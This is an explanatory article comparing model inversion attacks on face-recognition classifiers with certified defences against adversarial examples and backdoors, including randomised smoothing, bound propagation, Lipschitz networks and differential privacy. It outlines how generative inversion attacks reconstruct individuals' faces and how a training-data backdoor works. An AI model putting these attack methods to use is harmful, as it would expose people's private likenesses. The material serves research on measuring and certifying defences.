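# Certified Guarantees Against Model Inversion, Compared with Certified Defences Against Adversarial and Backdoor Attacks

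## What are model inversion, backdoors, adversarial examples and certified guarantees?

Model inversion is a privacy attack in which someone with access to a trained machine learning model uses it to reconstruct private data, or a recognisable likeness of it. The usual target is a face recognition network, and the usual result is a picture of someone the network learned to recognise. Adversarial examples and backdoors are attacks on the same kind of network, but they are meant to make it give a wrong answer. Some defences against these two attacks come with a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed. Defences against inversion mostly come with test results instead, in which their designers ran known attacks and found that they performed poorly.

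*Privacy in Pharmacogenetics* (Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues, 2014) introduced model inversion. It used a linear model for dosing the blood thinner warfarin to guess patients' genetic markers, up to 22 percentage points more accurately than guessing from population frequencies. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) recovered recognisable faces from small neural networks. *The Secret Revealer* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019) extended the attack to deep networks by adding a generative model to the search, and generative attacks have dominated work on images since 2020.

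### One classifier, three attacks

Suppose a firm trains a network on thirty photos of each of its 1,000 employees. Given a photo $x$, the network $f_\theta$, with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts), returns 1,000 confidence scores that add up to 1. The system reports the name with the highest score.

An adversarial example is a changed query. The attacker takes a photo $x$ of employee 12 and adds a pattern $u$, too faint for a person to notice, so that $f_\theta(x+u)$ gives its highest score to employee 857. The attacker does not change the weights or the training photos.

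A backdoor starts earlier, in the training data. The attacker adds a few dozen photos of various people in yellow-framed glasses, all labelled as employee 857, who has access to the vault. The network learns the real faces, but also learns that yellow frames mean 857. It still performs as well on ordinary photos, so an accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor. When someone wearing the glasses (the trigger) walks up to the camera, the network identifies them as employee 857.

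Model inversion does its harm on the attacker's own computer, where the attacker reconstructs a picture of employee 12. The attack doesn't change the network, its training data or its inputs. The attacker may send queries, but the network can answer all of them correctly.

This makes it awkward to state a theorem about inversion, because someone must first decide how good a reconstruction has to be to count as a leak. Adversarial and backdoor attacks succeed when the model outputs a wrong label, so a theorem can use the precise condition that the label does not change.

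Attacks also depend on what the attacker can access. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights, perhaps from a stolen phone, and can compute gradients, which show how to alter an image to raise a given score. An attacker with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. In the label-only case, each output is only a name, but the survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) lists attacks that work even with this limited information.

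### What an inversion attack recovers

Papers use the word "inversion" for two different goals and switch between them. The attacker may want to recover a particular training record, such as photo 17 of employee 12, including that day's shirt and haircut. Or they may want a likeness of the class, meaning any picture from which a colleague would recognise employee 12.

*Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) states that inversion lets an adversary fully reconstruct the training samples. Yet *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022), whose method became the standard test for defences on high-resolution images, states that it does not try to recreate the original photos. It targets the features that characterise a person, such as hair colour, wrinkles and the distance between the pupils, and ignores background and clothing. *Variational Model Inversion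 Attacks* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2022) shifts from the first goal to the second in consecutive sentences, first saying that the attacker tries to recover the private dataset, then defining success as producing realistic and diverse samples that describe each class.

An attacker may also try to recover the private input behind an observed output. Suppose the camera at the firm's door turns each visitor's photo into a few hundred numbers and sends only those numbers to a server. Someone who intercepts them may try to rebuild the photo, even if it was never in the training set. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, count attacks as model inversion whether they start from outputs, gradients or intermediate representations like these numbers. One common method is to train a decoder. The attacker feeds public photos through the network, collects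 the outputs, and trains a second network to map each output back to its photo.

A proof's usefulness depends on which of these it covers. Even with a guarantee that nobody can rebuild photo 17, an attacker could still produce an excellent portrait of employee 12 from what all thirty photos have in common. Neither a guarantee for training records nor one for classes protects a photo that a visitor's phone encodes later.

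Membership inference is a separate attack from model inversion, although the literature abbreviates both to MIA. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) defines it as determining whether a given record was in a model's training set, using black-box access to the model. The attacker already has the record, such as a photo, whereas an attacker using model inversion is trying to obtain one.

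### How a modern attack finds a face

The obvious approach is to start from a blank image and adjust the pixels until the score for employee 12 approaches 1. This gives a blurry face on small networks, but on deep networks, as Zhou and colleagues explain, it produces images that score highly but are meaningless to a human viewer, which makes them adversarial examples.

Modern attacks therefore search a smaller space. A generative adversarial network (GAN), trained on public photos of faces, contains a generator $G$ that turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent vector, into a realistic face $G(z)$. The attacker keeps the generator and the target network fixed and looks for a good $z$:

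$$\hat z=\arg\min_z\;\Big[-\log f_\theta(G(z))_c+\lambda\,L_{\text{prior}}(z)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta(G(z))_c$ is the target's score for employee $c$, so the first term shrinks as that score rises. The second term penalises unrealistic images, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the public photos showed none of the people in the private set. The attack started from five random latent vectors, took 1,500 gradient steps from each, and kept the result with the smallest first term.

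Struppek and colleagues use a generator that somebody else trained, and they drop the realism penalty because it pulls results towards the public photos. Their attack first samples many latent vectors and keeps the promising ones. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023) gives typical numbers of 200 candidates per person, chosen from 2,000 samples for FaceScrub and 5,000 for CelebA, both datasets of celebrity photos. Gradient steps then improve each candidate.

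Struppek and colleagues also replaced the loss with a distance in hyperbolic space, which they call the Poincaré loss. The gradient of the original loss, $-\log f_\theta(\cdot)_c$, with respect to the network's raw output for class $c$ is $f_\theta(\cdot)_c-1$, which approaches 0 as the score approaches 1. The search can then stall near its starting face, which scores high but has the wrong features. The Poincaré loss keeps the gradient large enough for the search to continue. Finally, the attacker applies random crops and similar changes to every result and keeps the images whose scores stay high.

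A high score from the target network is still poor evidence of a likeness. Struppek and colleagues show three generated images that a target network assigns to the same person with scores close to 1.0, though none of them shares that person's characteristic features. An attacker without a photo for comparison cannot tell such failures from successes. Researchers, who do have the photos, usually report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that an independent classifier assigns to the targeted person, as a stand-in for human judgement. The 2015 study by Fredrikson and colleagues instead asked paid online workers to pick the person out of a line-up using the recovered image. For the simplest network, the workers succeeded more than 80% of the time.

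Part of any reconstructed face also comes from the generator, which produces plausible faces whether or not the target model leaks anything. A fair measure of leakage must exclude what a good guesser could produce without access to the target model.

### The parts of a certificate

A certificate is a proof that a stated property holds against every attack within a stated threat model, sometimes with a small stated chance of error. For adversarial examples, the threat model might be an attacker who holds the weights and may move a photo by a Euclidean distance of at most $r$ in pixel space. The property is that the predicted name stays the same:

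$$\arg\max_j f_\theta(x+u)_j=\arg\max_j f_\theta(x)_j\quad\text{for every } u \text{ with } \|u\|_2\le r$$

The largest $r$ for which a method can prove this is the certified radius of that photo. Because the proof covers every change within that radius, it includes attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover attacks outside the threat model, so a certificate for faint pixel changes does not protect against a pair of yellow glasses.

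Certificates against backdoors assume that the attacker can make a limited number of changes to the training set. A typical certificate guarantees that the prediction for a given photo would be the same whichever $m$ training records the attacker had inserted or altered.

Certified guarantees can involve two probabilities that are easily confused. The first is the chance that the certificate is false. Randomised smoothing, for example, predicts by majority vote over many noisy copies of a photo. An exact vote would require infinitely many copies, so the method estimates it from a sample, which leaves a small risk, say one in a thousand, that the certificate is false. The second is the chance of a successful attack that a true certificate still allows. If a certificate against inversion states a limit of 5%, the attacker could succeed 5% of the time without making the certificate false.

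An empirical defence is supported only by its measured performance against particular attacks. For example, Fredrikson and colleagues found in 2015 that rounding the confidence scores drastically weakened their attack on face recognition, but they noted that they had not checked whether an attacker could adapt. Label-only attacks have since made this defence much less reassuring, because they need only the predicted name and so are unaffected by rounding.

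Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, point out that a measured reconstruction rate is a lower bound on exposure, because a low rate may mean either a private model or a weak attack. In their example, the standard Plug & Play attack reached an attack accuracy of 0.823 on an undefended FaceScrub classifier. With a different loss and a step size ten times larger, it reached 0.969 on the same classifier, so the first figure had understated the leak.

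### Differential privacy

Privacy research does have a certificate of its own, with a "for every" in the right place. Differential privacy is a property of a randomised procedure, here the training algorithm $M$, which takes a dataset and returns weights. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, call two datasets adjacent (others say neighbouring) if one contains a single record that the other lacks. $M$ satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets $d$ and $d'$ and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

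$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+\delta$$

One photo can raise the probability of any outcome by a factor of about 1.1 at $\varepsilon=0.1$, 2.7 at $\varepsilon=1$, and nearly 3,000 at $\varepsilon=8$. The term $\delta$ allows for a small probability that the pure $\varepsilon$ guarantee fails. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping $\delta$ below one divided by the number of records, or about 0.00003 for the firm's 30,000 photos.

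If $S$ is the set of all weights on which some attack succeeds, the inequality caps how much more often that attack works because photo 17 was in the training set, however clever the attack is. Abadi and colleagues assume an adversary who knows the training procedure, has the weights and any amount of side information, and may even control all the other training records. This adversary is far stronger than any in the inversion experiments. But the guarantee only compares training with the photo to training without it, and it sets no direct limit on how much an attacker learns in both cases.

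It also covers one record at a time. Getting from a dataset with $k$ photos of employee 12 to a dataset with none takes $k$ removals, and each removal costs another factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. Chaining the inequality gives group privacy:

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S]\le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S]+k\,e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\,\delta$$

So for $k$ records, $\varepsilon$ becomes $k\varepsilon$. With thirty photos, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$, the right-hand side is far above 1. No probability exceeds 1, so the inequality rules out nothing. The firm could instead count each person's whole set of photos as one record. Then the guarantee would protect people, but the training noise would have to hide thirty photos at once.

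The standard way to train a network under this definition is DP-SGD, the differentially private version of stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent repeatedly draws a random batch of examples, computes for each one the gradient $g_i$ of the error with respect to the weights, and moves the weights against the average. DP-SGD makes two changes. It first clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$, and then it adds Gaussian noise to the sum:

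$$\bar g_i=\frac{g_i}{\max(1,\|g_i\|_2/C)},\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\frac{a}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2I)\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the step size, $L$ the expected batch size and $\sigma$ the noise level. Clipping makes a proof possible, because without it one odd photo could have an enormous gradient that no fixed amount of noise would reliably hide. After clipping, no photo can shift the sum by more than $C$, and the noise has scale $\sigma C$ in every direction.

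Each training step leaks a little information, and a calculation called a privacy accountant adds up the leakage over the whole run. Abadi and colleagues consider a run of 10,000 steps in which each batch holds 1% of the data, with $\sigma=4$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. The best earlier theorem gave $\varepsilon\approx9.34$, and their own accountant gave $\varepsilon\approx1.26$. The second value is lower because the proof is tighter; the model is equally private in both cases. A proved $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on leakage and a measured attack rate is a lower bound, so the true leakage lies between them.

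The added noise makes models less accurate. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) describes significant losses, and results that depend heavily on the clipping threshold, the noise level and the batch size. In 2014, Fredrikson and colleagues studied the clinical effects for warfarin dosing, using private algorithms other than DP-SGD. A privacy budget of $\varepsilon\le1$ stopped their inversion attack. In simulated trials, however, models with $\varepsilon\le5$ raised the risk of death and other bad outcomes by a factor of up to 1.26 compared with giving every patient the same starting dose.

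## How can a classifier be proved stable against adversarial examples?

Certifying the firm's door camera for a photo $x$ of employee 12 means proving that no pattern $u$ of length at most $r$ changes the name the camera reports. There are too many patterns to try them all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that stronger attacks later broke many defences that researchers had only tested, which is why some researchers turned to proofs.

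Some of these proofs treat the network as a black box and add random noise to its input. Others calculate layer by layer how far a change in the photo can move the scores. A certificate covers one photo at a time and shows only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a confidently wrong model with a certificate stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, the share of test photos that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$.

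### Randomised smoothing

Cohen and colleagues start from any classifier $f$ and build a new one, $g$. The new classifier returns whichever name $f$ gives most often when random Gaussian noise $\xi$ disturbs the photo:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;\Pr\big[f(x+\xi)=c\big],\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). The noise masks the attacks it protects against because it is much larger than they are. On a colour photo of 224 × 224 pixels with $\sigma=0.5$, the noise typically has a Euclidean length of about 194, while the certified radii are around 1.

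Let $p_A$ be the probability that $f$ gives the most common name under noise, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues prove that $g$ returns the same name for every photo within a distance

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

of $x$. The function $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal random number falls below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. Suppose that $\sigma=0.5$ and that $f$ names employee 12 on 95% of noisy copies and employee 857 on the other 5%. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.95)\approx1.645$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.05)\approx-1.645$, the radius is $0.25\times3.29\approx0.82$. The formula requires nothing of $f$ except these two probabilities, so $f$ can be a network of any size and design.

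Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the certification procedure estimates it:

1. It runs 100 noisy copies of the photo through $f$ and takes the most common name as its candidate.
2. It runs 100,000 fresh noisy copies through $f$ and counts how often the candidate appears.
3. From that count it computes a lower confidence bound $\underline{p_A}$, which exceeds the true $p_A$ with probability at most $\alpha=0.001$.
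4. If $\underline{p_A}$ is above one half, it sets $p_B$ to $1-\underline{p_A}$ and returns the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise it abstains.

The second batch has to be fresh because the name that won the first count may have won partly by luck. If employee 12 gets 95,000 of the 100,000 votes, the lower bound is about 0.948 and the radius falls slightly, from 0.82 to 0.81. With 950 votes out of 1,000, the certified radius is only about 0.72.

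Sampling also limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives all $n$ copies the same name, the best available lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$. For 100,000 copies this gives a maximum radius of about $3.8\sigma$, however stable the classifier is. A larger $\sigma$ raises this maximum but destroys more of the picture, which lowers accuracy.

An ordinary network does badly as the base classifier $f$ because it was trained on photos without this noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore train $f$ on noisy photos. A later method instead puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The denoiser is usually a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Its output still differs a little from a real photo, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) improves the certificates by adapting the classifier to that difference.

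*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) adds the noise to the labels of the training set instead of to pixels.

### Why the radius is valid

The proof bounds how badly the vote could go at a shifted photo $x+u$, given only the vote at $x$. Suppose there are only two names, and let $S$ be the set of all images that $f$ labels as employee 12. Noisy copies of $x$ land in $S$ with probability at least $p_A$. The attacker wants noisy copies of $x+u$ to land in $S$ less than half the time, so the prover looks for the worst case among all sets that satisfy the bound at $x$, which is the set where noisy copies of $x+u$ land least often.

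This is a classical problem in statistics. Imagine a tester who sees one noisy image and must decide whether it came from the Gaussian centred on $x$ or the one centred on $x+u$. The tester answers "$x$" whenever the image lies in $S$. The worst $S$ for the defender is the best test for this tester, because it accepts images from $x$ at the required rate $p_A$ and as few as possible from $x+u$. The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the form of the most powerful test, which accepts the images $y$ with the lowest ratio of the second density to the first. For two Gaussians of equal width, that ratio is

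$$\exp\!\left(\frac{u^\top(y-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|u\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It depends only on how far $y$ lies from $x$ in the direction of $u$. The worst classifier therefore cuts image space with a flat boundary at right angles to $u$ and gives everything on the near side to employee 12. To hold a share $p_A$ of the first Gaussian, the boundary must lie at a distance $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. The second Gaussian has its centre closer to the boundary by $\|u\|_2$, so its share on the near side is

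$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|u\|_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

This bound stays above one half exactly when $\|u\|_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example with $\sigma=0.5$ and $p_A=0.95$, employee 12 keeps at least 80% of the vote at a distance of 0.4 and nearly 52% at 0.8. Past 0.82, some classifier consistent with everything known about $f$ changes its answer. With more than two names, the same argument gives an upper bound on the runner-up's share of the vote, and $R$ is the distance at which the two bounds meet.

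So the radius is the largest that can be proved from the vote shares alone. Real networks are rarely as vulnerable as the flat-boundary classifier, so the true distance to the nearest adversarial example is often larger.

### The earlier proof from differential privacy

PixelDP, introduced in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018), was the first certified defence to work at the scale of ImageNet, a set of photos in 1,000 classes. Its proof uses differential privacy, which normally limits how much one record in a dataset can affect an output. PixelDP treats a single photo as the dataset and its pixels as the records. A noise layer near the start of the network makes the scores $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private with respect to any change in the photo up to a chosen length $L$. The later layers can process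 the noisy values in any way, because further processing can't weaken a differential privacy guarantee.

Let $A_k(x)$ be the randomised score for class $k$, between 0 and 1. Lecuyer and colleagues show that its average obeys the same kind of inequality as the probabilities do:

$$\mathbb E[A_k(x)]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb E[A_k(x+u)]+\delta\qquad\text{for every } u\text{ with }\|u\|\le L$$

For the top class, this limits how far the average score can fall. With $x$ and $x+u$ swapped, it limits how far any other average can rise. The prediction is certain to survive if the top class $k$ satisfies

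$$\mathbb E[A_k(x)]>e^{2\varepsilon}\max_{i\ne k}\mathbb E[A_i(x)]+(1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

With average scores of 0.95 and 0.05 and $\varepsilon=1$, this holds for any $\delta$ up to about 0.156. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise then gives a radius of about 0.25 at $\sigma=0.5$, while Cohen and colleagues' theorem gives 0.82 for the same noise and votes. The difference comes entirely from the proof, because differential privacy limits how much the probability of every possible event can change, while the theorem limits only how much the vote can change.

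A $\delta$ of 0.156 would be useless for protecting personal records, but it is harmless here because the proof only has to show that one average stays above another. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that their use of differential privacy is unrelated to keeping the training set private. A PixelDP network limits how much a pixel of the *query* affects the answer, but someone could train it on employees' photos with no privacy protection.

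*Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, compares smoothing proofs based on differential privacy, Rényi divergence and the worst-case classifier, and finds that worst-case classifier proofs perform best. Differential privacy still has some use. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies it to a diffusion model that uses the photo to guide noise removal, and one version has higher robust accuracy than standard denoised smoothing on ImageNet at the high noise levels $\sigma=1.5$ and $2$.

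### Bounds computed through the layers

Someone who has the network's weights can avoid sampling by using bound propagation, which starts with the set of allowed photos and computes, layer by layer, limits on every value the network could produce from them. If the lower limit on employee 12's score is above the upper limit on everyone else's, the certificate holds with no chance of error from sampling.

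A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let the first neuron score employee 12 and the second score employee 857:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For the input $(1,\,0.5)$ the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, so the network outputs "employee 12" with a margin of 1. The attacker may change each input value by up to 0.2. This limit uses the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which measures the largest change to any single value, whereas the Euclidean or $\ell_2$ norm measures the length of the whole change.

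Interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for each value. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in terms of the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each interval. A layer with weights $W$ and offset $b$ turns them into

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. The two sums have centres 1.5 and 0.5, and each has half-width $0.2+0.2=0.4$. ReLU only ever increases, so it can act on the two ends of each interval separately. This gives $h_1\in[1.1,\,1.9]$ and $h_2\in[0.1,\,0.9]$. The margin is at least $1.1-0.9=0.2$, which proves that the answer can't change.

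If the attacker can now change each input by up to 0.3, the intervals become $[0.9,\,2.1]$ and $[0,\,1.1]$, and the method's lower bound on the margin is $0.9-1.1=-0.2$. The certificate fails even though the answer is still safe, because the bound combines the first score's minimum, at $(0.7,\,0.2)$, with the second score's maximum, at $(1.3,\,0.2)$, and no single input produces both. Interval propagation ignores how the neurons' values depend on each other, and in a deep network the resulting loss of precision accumulates at every layer.

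Linear relaxation keeps the connection. Before its ReLU, the second neuron's sum $z_2=x_1-x_2$ lies between $-0.1$ and $1.1$. The bend at zero is awkward, but over this range a straight line from one end of the curve to the other lies on or above it, so $h_2\le0.917\,z_2+0.092$. The first neuron's sum is always positive here, so $h_1=x_1+x_2$ exactly. Therefore

$$h_1-h_2\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)-0.917\,(x_1-x_2)-0.092\;=\;0.083\,x_1+1.917\,x_2-0.092$$

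Most of the $x_1$ term has cancelled, which could not happen with interval propagation. The smallest allowed values, $x_1=0.7$ and $x_2=0.2$, give a margin of at least 0.35, so the certificate succeeds.

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) introduced CROWN, which does this for whole networks. CROWN encloses each neuron's activation curve between two lines and can choose different lines for each neuron to get tighter bounds. It also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh and the sigmoid. Successors such as α-CROWN and β-CROWN tune the lines' slopes by gradient descent and combine the lines with branching.

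Branching removes the remaining error by considering each side of a bend separately. If $z_2\ge0$, the margin is $(x_1+x_2)-(x_1-x_2)=2x_2$, which is at least 0.4. If $z_2<0$, the second score is zero and the margin is $x_1+x_2$, which is at least 0.9. The true minimum is therefore 0.4, whereas linear relaxation gave a lower bound of 0.35. A branch-and-bound verifier splits on an uncertain neuron, bounds each half, discards the halves it has proved safe, and splits the others again.

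A network with $k$ uncertain neurons may have $2^k$ cases to check. An exact method, which always gives a definite answer, must solve an NP-complete problem for ReLU networks, and no known algorithm avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019 that exact methods had not scaled beyond about 100,000 activations, and had reached that size only on networks trained in a way that made them easier to verify but limited what they could express.

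Training can also tighten the bounds that take little compute. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, included the interval bounds in the training loss. These bounds are loose on an ordinary network, but with a careful training schedule the network adapts until they are tight. This gave better verified accuracy than more sophisticated methods of the time.

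### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A third option is to build the network so that its scores can't change quickly. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if the distance between two outputs is never more than $L$ times the distance between the two inputs. If the scores have this property in Euclidean distance, the certificate takes one line:

$$\text{certified radius}=\frac{\text{top score}-\text{second score}}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

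The $\sqrt2$ is there because the top score can fall while the second rises. The small network above has $L=\sqrt2$ and a margin of 1, so its certified radius is 0.5. This radius is exact, since the two scores tie when $x_2=0$, at a distance of 0.5 from the input.

The answer is exact because the weight matrix stretches every direction by the same amount, which ordinary layers don't do. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid $L$ for a deep network, but the result is usually far too large, because it is exact only if the direction each layer stretches most feeds into the direction the next layer stretches most. Designers therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, or layers close to them, so that every layer has a constant of at most 1. They also train for large margins, because the certified radius is the margin divided by a constant.

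A large margin alone does not guarantee stability. In an example from Brau and colleagues, ResNet-56, a standard network, has a margin of 10.2 on one photo, but the margin drops to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 around the same photo.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scales this design up to two billion parameters. Its optimiser moves each weight matrix along the set of orthogonal matrices, using an approximation to reduce the computation in each step. The approximation lets small errors build up, so the optimiser resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one at the end of every epoch (one pass through the training data). Instead of using convolutions, the network mixes neighbouring parts of the image by shifting some of its channels sideways or up and down, which preserves length. Attention, the main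 component of a transformer, has no finite Lipschitz constant in its usual form, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Smoothing is also a Lipschitz method. For any base classifier $f$, $\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ changes at a rate of at most $1/\sigma$ as the photo changes. The noise gives $g$ a known Lipschitz constant without restricting the weights of $f$, but nobody can evaluate $g$ exactly.

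### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2026

In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on ImageNet at full resolution. Cohen and colleagues used it to certify 49% of test photos at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3, choosing the best noise level for each radius. Random guessing would be right 0.1% of the time.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports much higher figures for a ready-made diffusion denoiser followed by a ready-made classifier. With $\sigma=0.5$, this combination certifies 64.4% of ImageNet photos at radius 0.5 and 52.4% at radius 1. The table also gives results for Lipschitz networks, some of them on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photos in ten classes. For smoothing, "accuracy without attack" means the accuracy of the smoothed classifier.

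| Dataset | Method | $\ell_2$ radius | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| ImageNet | Denoised smoothing, in Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| ImageNet | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| ImageNet | Denoised smoothing, in Sun and colleagues | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
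| ImageNet | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Denoised smoothing, in Sun and colleagues | 0.5 | 86.6% | 57.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |

Hu and colleagues describe their results as the state of the art for deterministic certificates. On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies more than twice as many photos as their method does, but each certificate has a small chance of being wrong because smoothing relies on sampling.

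Sun and colleagues add a second smoothed network that picks a noise level for each photo, so that one system can serve both small and large radii. On ImageNet, after fine-tuning, it certifies 60.6% at radius 0.5, 48.0% at radius 1 and 17.0% at radius 2. It beats the earlier methods of this kind at most radii, but in their own results the plain denoiser at $\sigma=0.5$ does better up to radius 1.5. The plain version drops to zero at radius 2 because the largest radius it can certify with their 10,000 samples is about $3.2\sigma$, or 1.6.

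*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 76.1% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 3 in the $\ell_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute pixel changes. The best earlier method in its comparison reaches 29.2%. But the new method replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network around each photo. A certificate for the real network would also need a bound on the error of that approximation, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

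Proofs are weaker in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier CIFAR-10 results for networks trained with interval bounds and related methods. The best certified accuracy is 62.7% when each pixel value may change by 2/255, and 35.3% when it may change by 8/255. The networks tested at 8/255 are right only 49% to 52% of the time even without an attack. Adversarial training, which trains on attacked images and gives no proof, has reached a measured accuracy of 74% under attack at 8/255. Some of the gap between 74% and 35.3% may be due to attacks that nobody has found yet, and some is due to the accuracy that certified training gives up.

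### What the certificates leave out

The radii are small. Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by the full 255 steps of brightness, 100 values by 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A change of this radius spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour photo is less than one step per value.

Distance in pixel space is also a poor measure of how much a photo's meaning changes. If yellow glasses change 1,000 pixel values by half the brightness range, the change has a length of about 16, far larger than any radius in the table. Moving the whole photo one pixel to the left can also exceed the radius, though nobody would notice. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge that some attacks don't fit any norm bound, and their proof doesn't cover those.

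A certificate in one norm may not help much in another. Lai and colleagues' network, BRONet, has 70.6% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.14, but its measured accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack of 8/255 is 21.0%. These results are compatible because changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 photo by 8/255 moves it an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, well outside the certified radius.

Smoothing is also slow. In 2019 it took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photo on a single graphics card. Sun and colleagues report 14 seconds per CIFAR-10 photo for denoised smoothing on a newer card with a tenth of the samples, and 23 seconds for their dual version. Hu and colleagues complain that this slowness has limited most evaluations to 1,000 test photos or fewer. A camera could answer faster by taking only 100 samples, which Cohen and colleagues did in 0.15 seconds, but it would then abstain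 on 12% of ordinary ImageNet photos. An attacker can make abstention much more common by finding a nearby photo where the vote is almost tied. The certificate doesn't rule this out, because the exact majority stays the same, but the employee is still locked out when the camera abstains.

Certified networks also lose accuracy on ordinary photos. The large BEiT classifier used in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* correctly classifies 88.6% of clean ImageNet photos. Sun and colleagues' smoothed classifier, built on a BEiT model, reaches 74.4% at $\sigma=0.5$ and 56.0% at $\sigma=1$. A Lipschitz network certified at radius 1 reaches 41.0%.

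Finally, the theorems assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. Brau and colleagues describe how a formal check of the software for one Lipschitz method uncovered exploitable errors. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks could find adversarial examples within that radius. A common method for estimating a layer's Lipschitz constant approaches the true value from below. If the program stops early, it divides the margin by too small a number and reports too large a radius.

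### Why these proofs are possible at all

The prover can write down the set of allowed inputs, $\{x+u:\|u\|_2\le r\}$, before any attack takes place, and failure means a change of label. Both definitions are mathematical statements about the network and the photo, so the prover doesn't need to know how the attacker searches, what they already know about employee 12, or whether a person would find the altered photo convincing.

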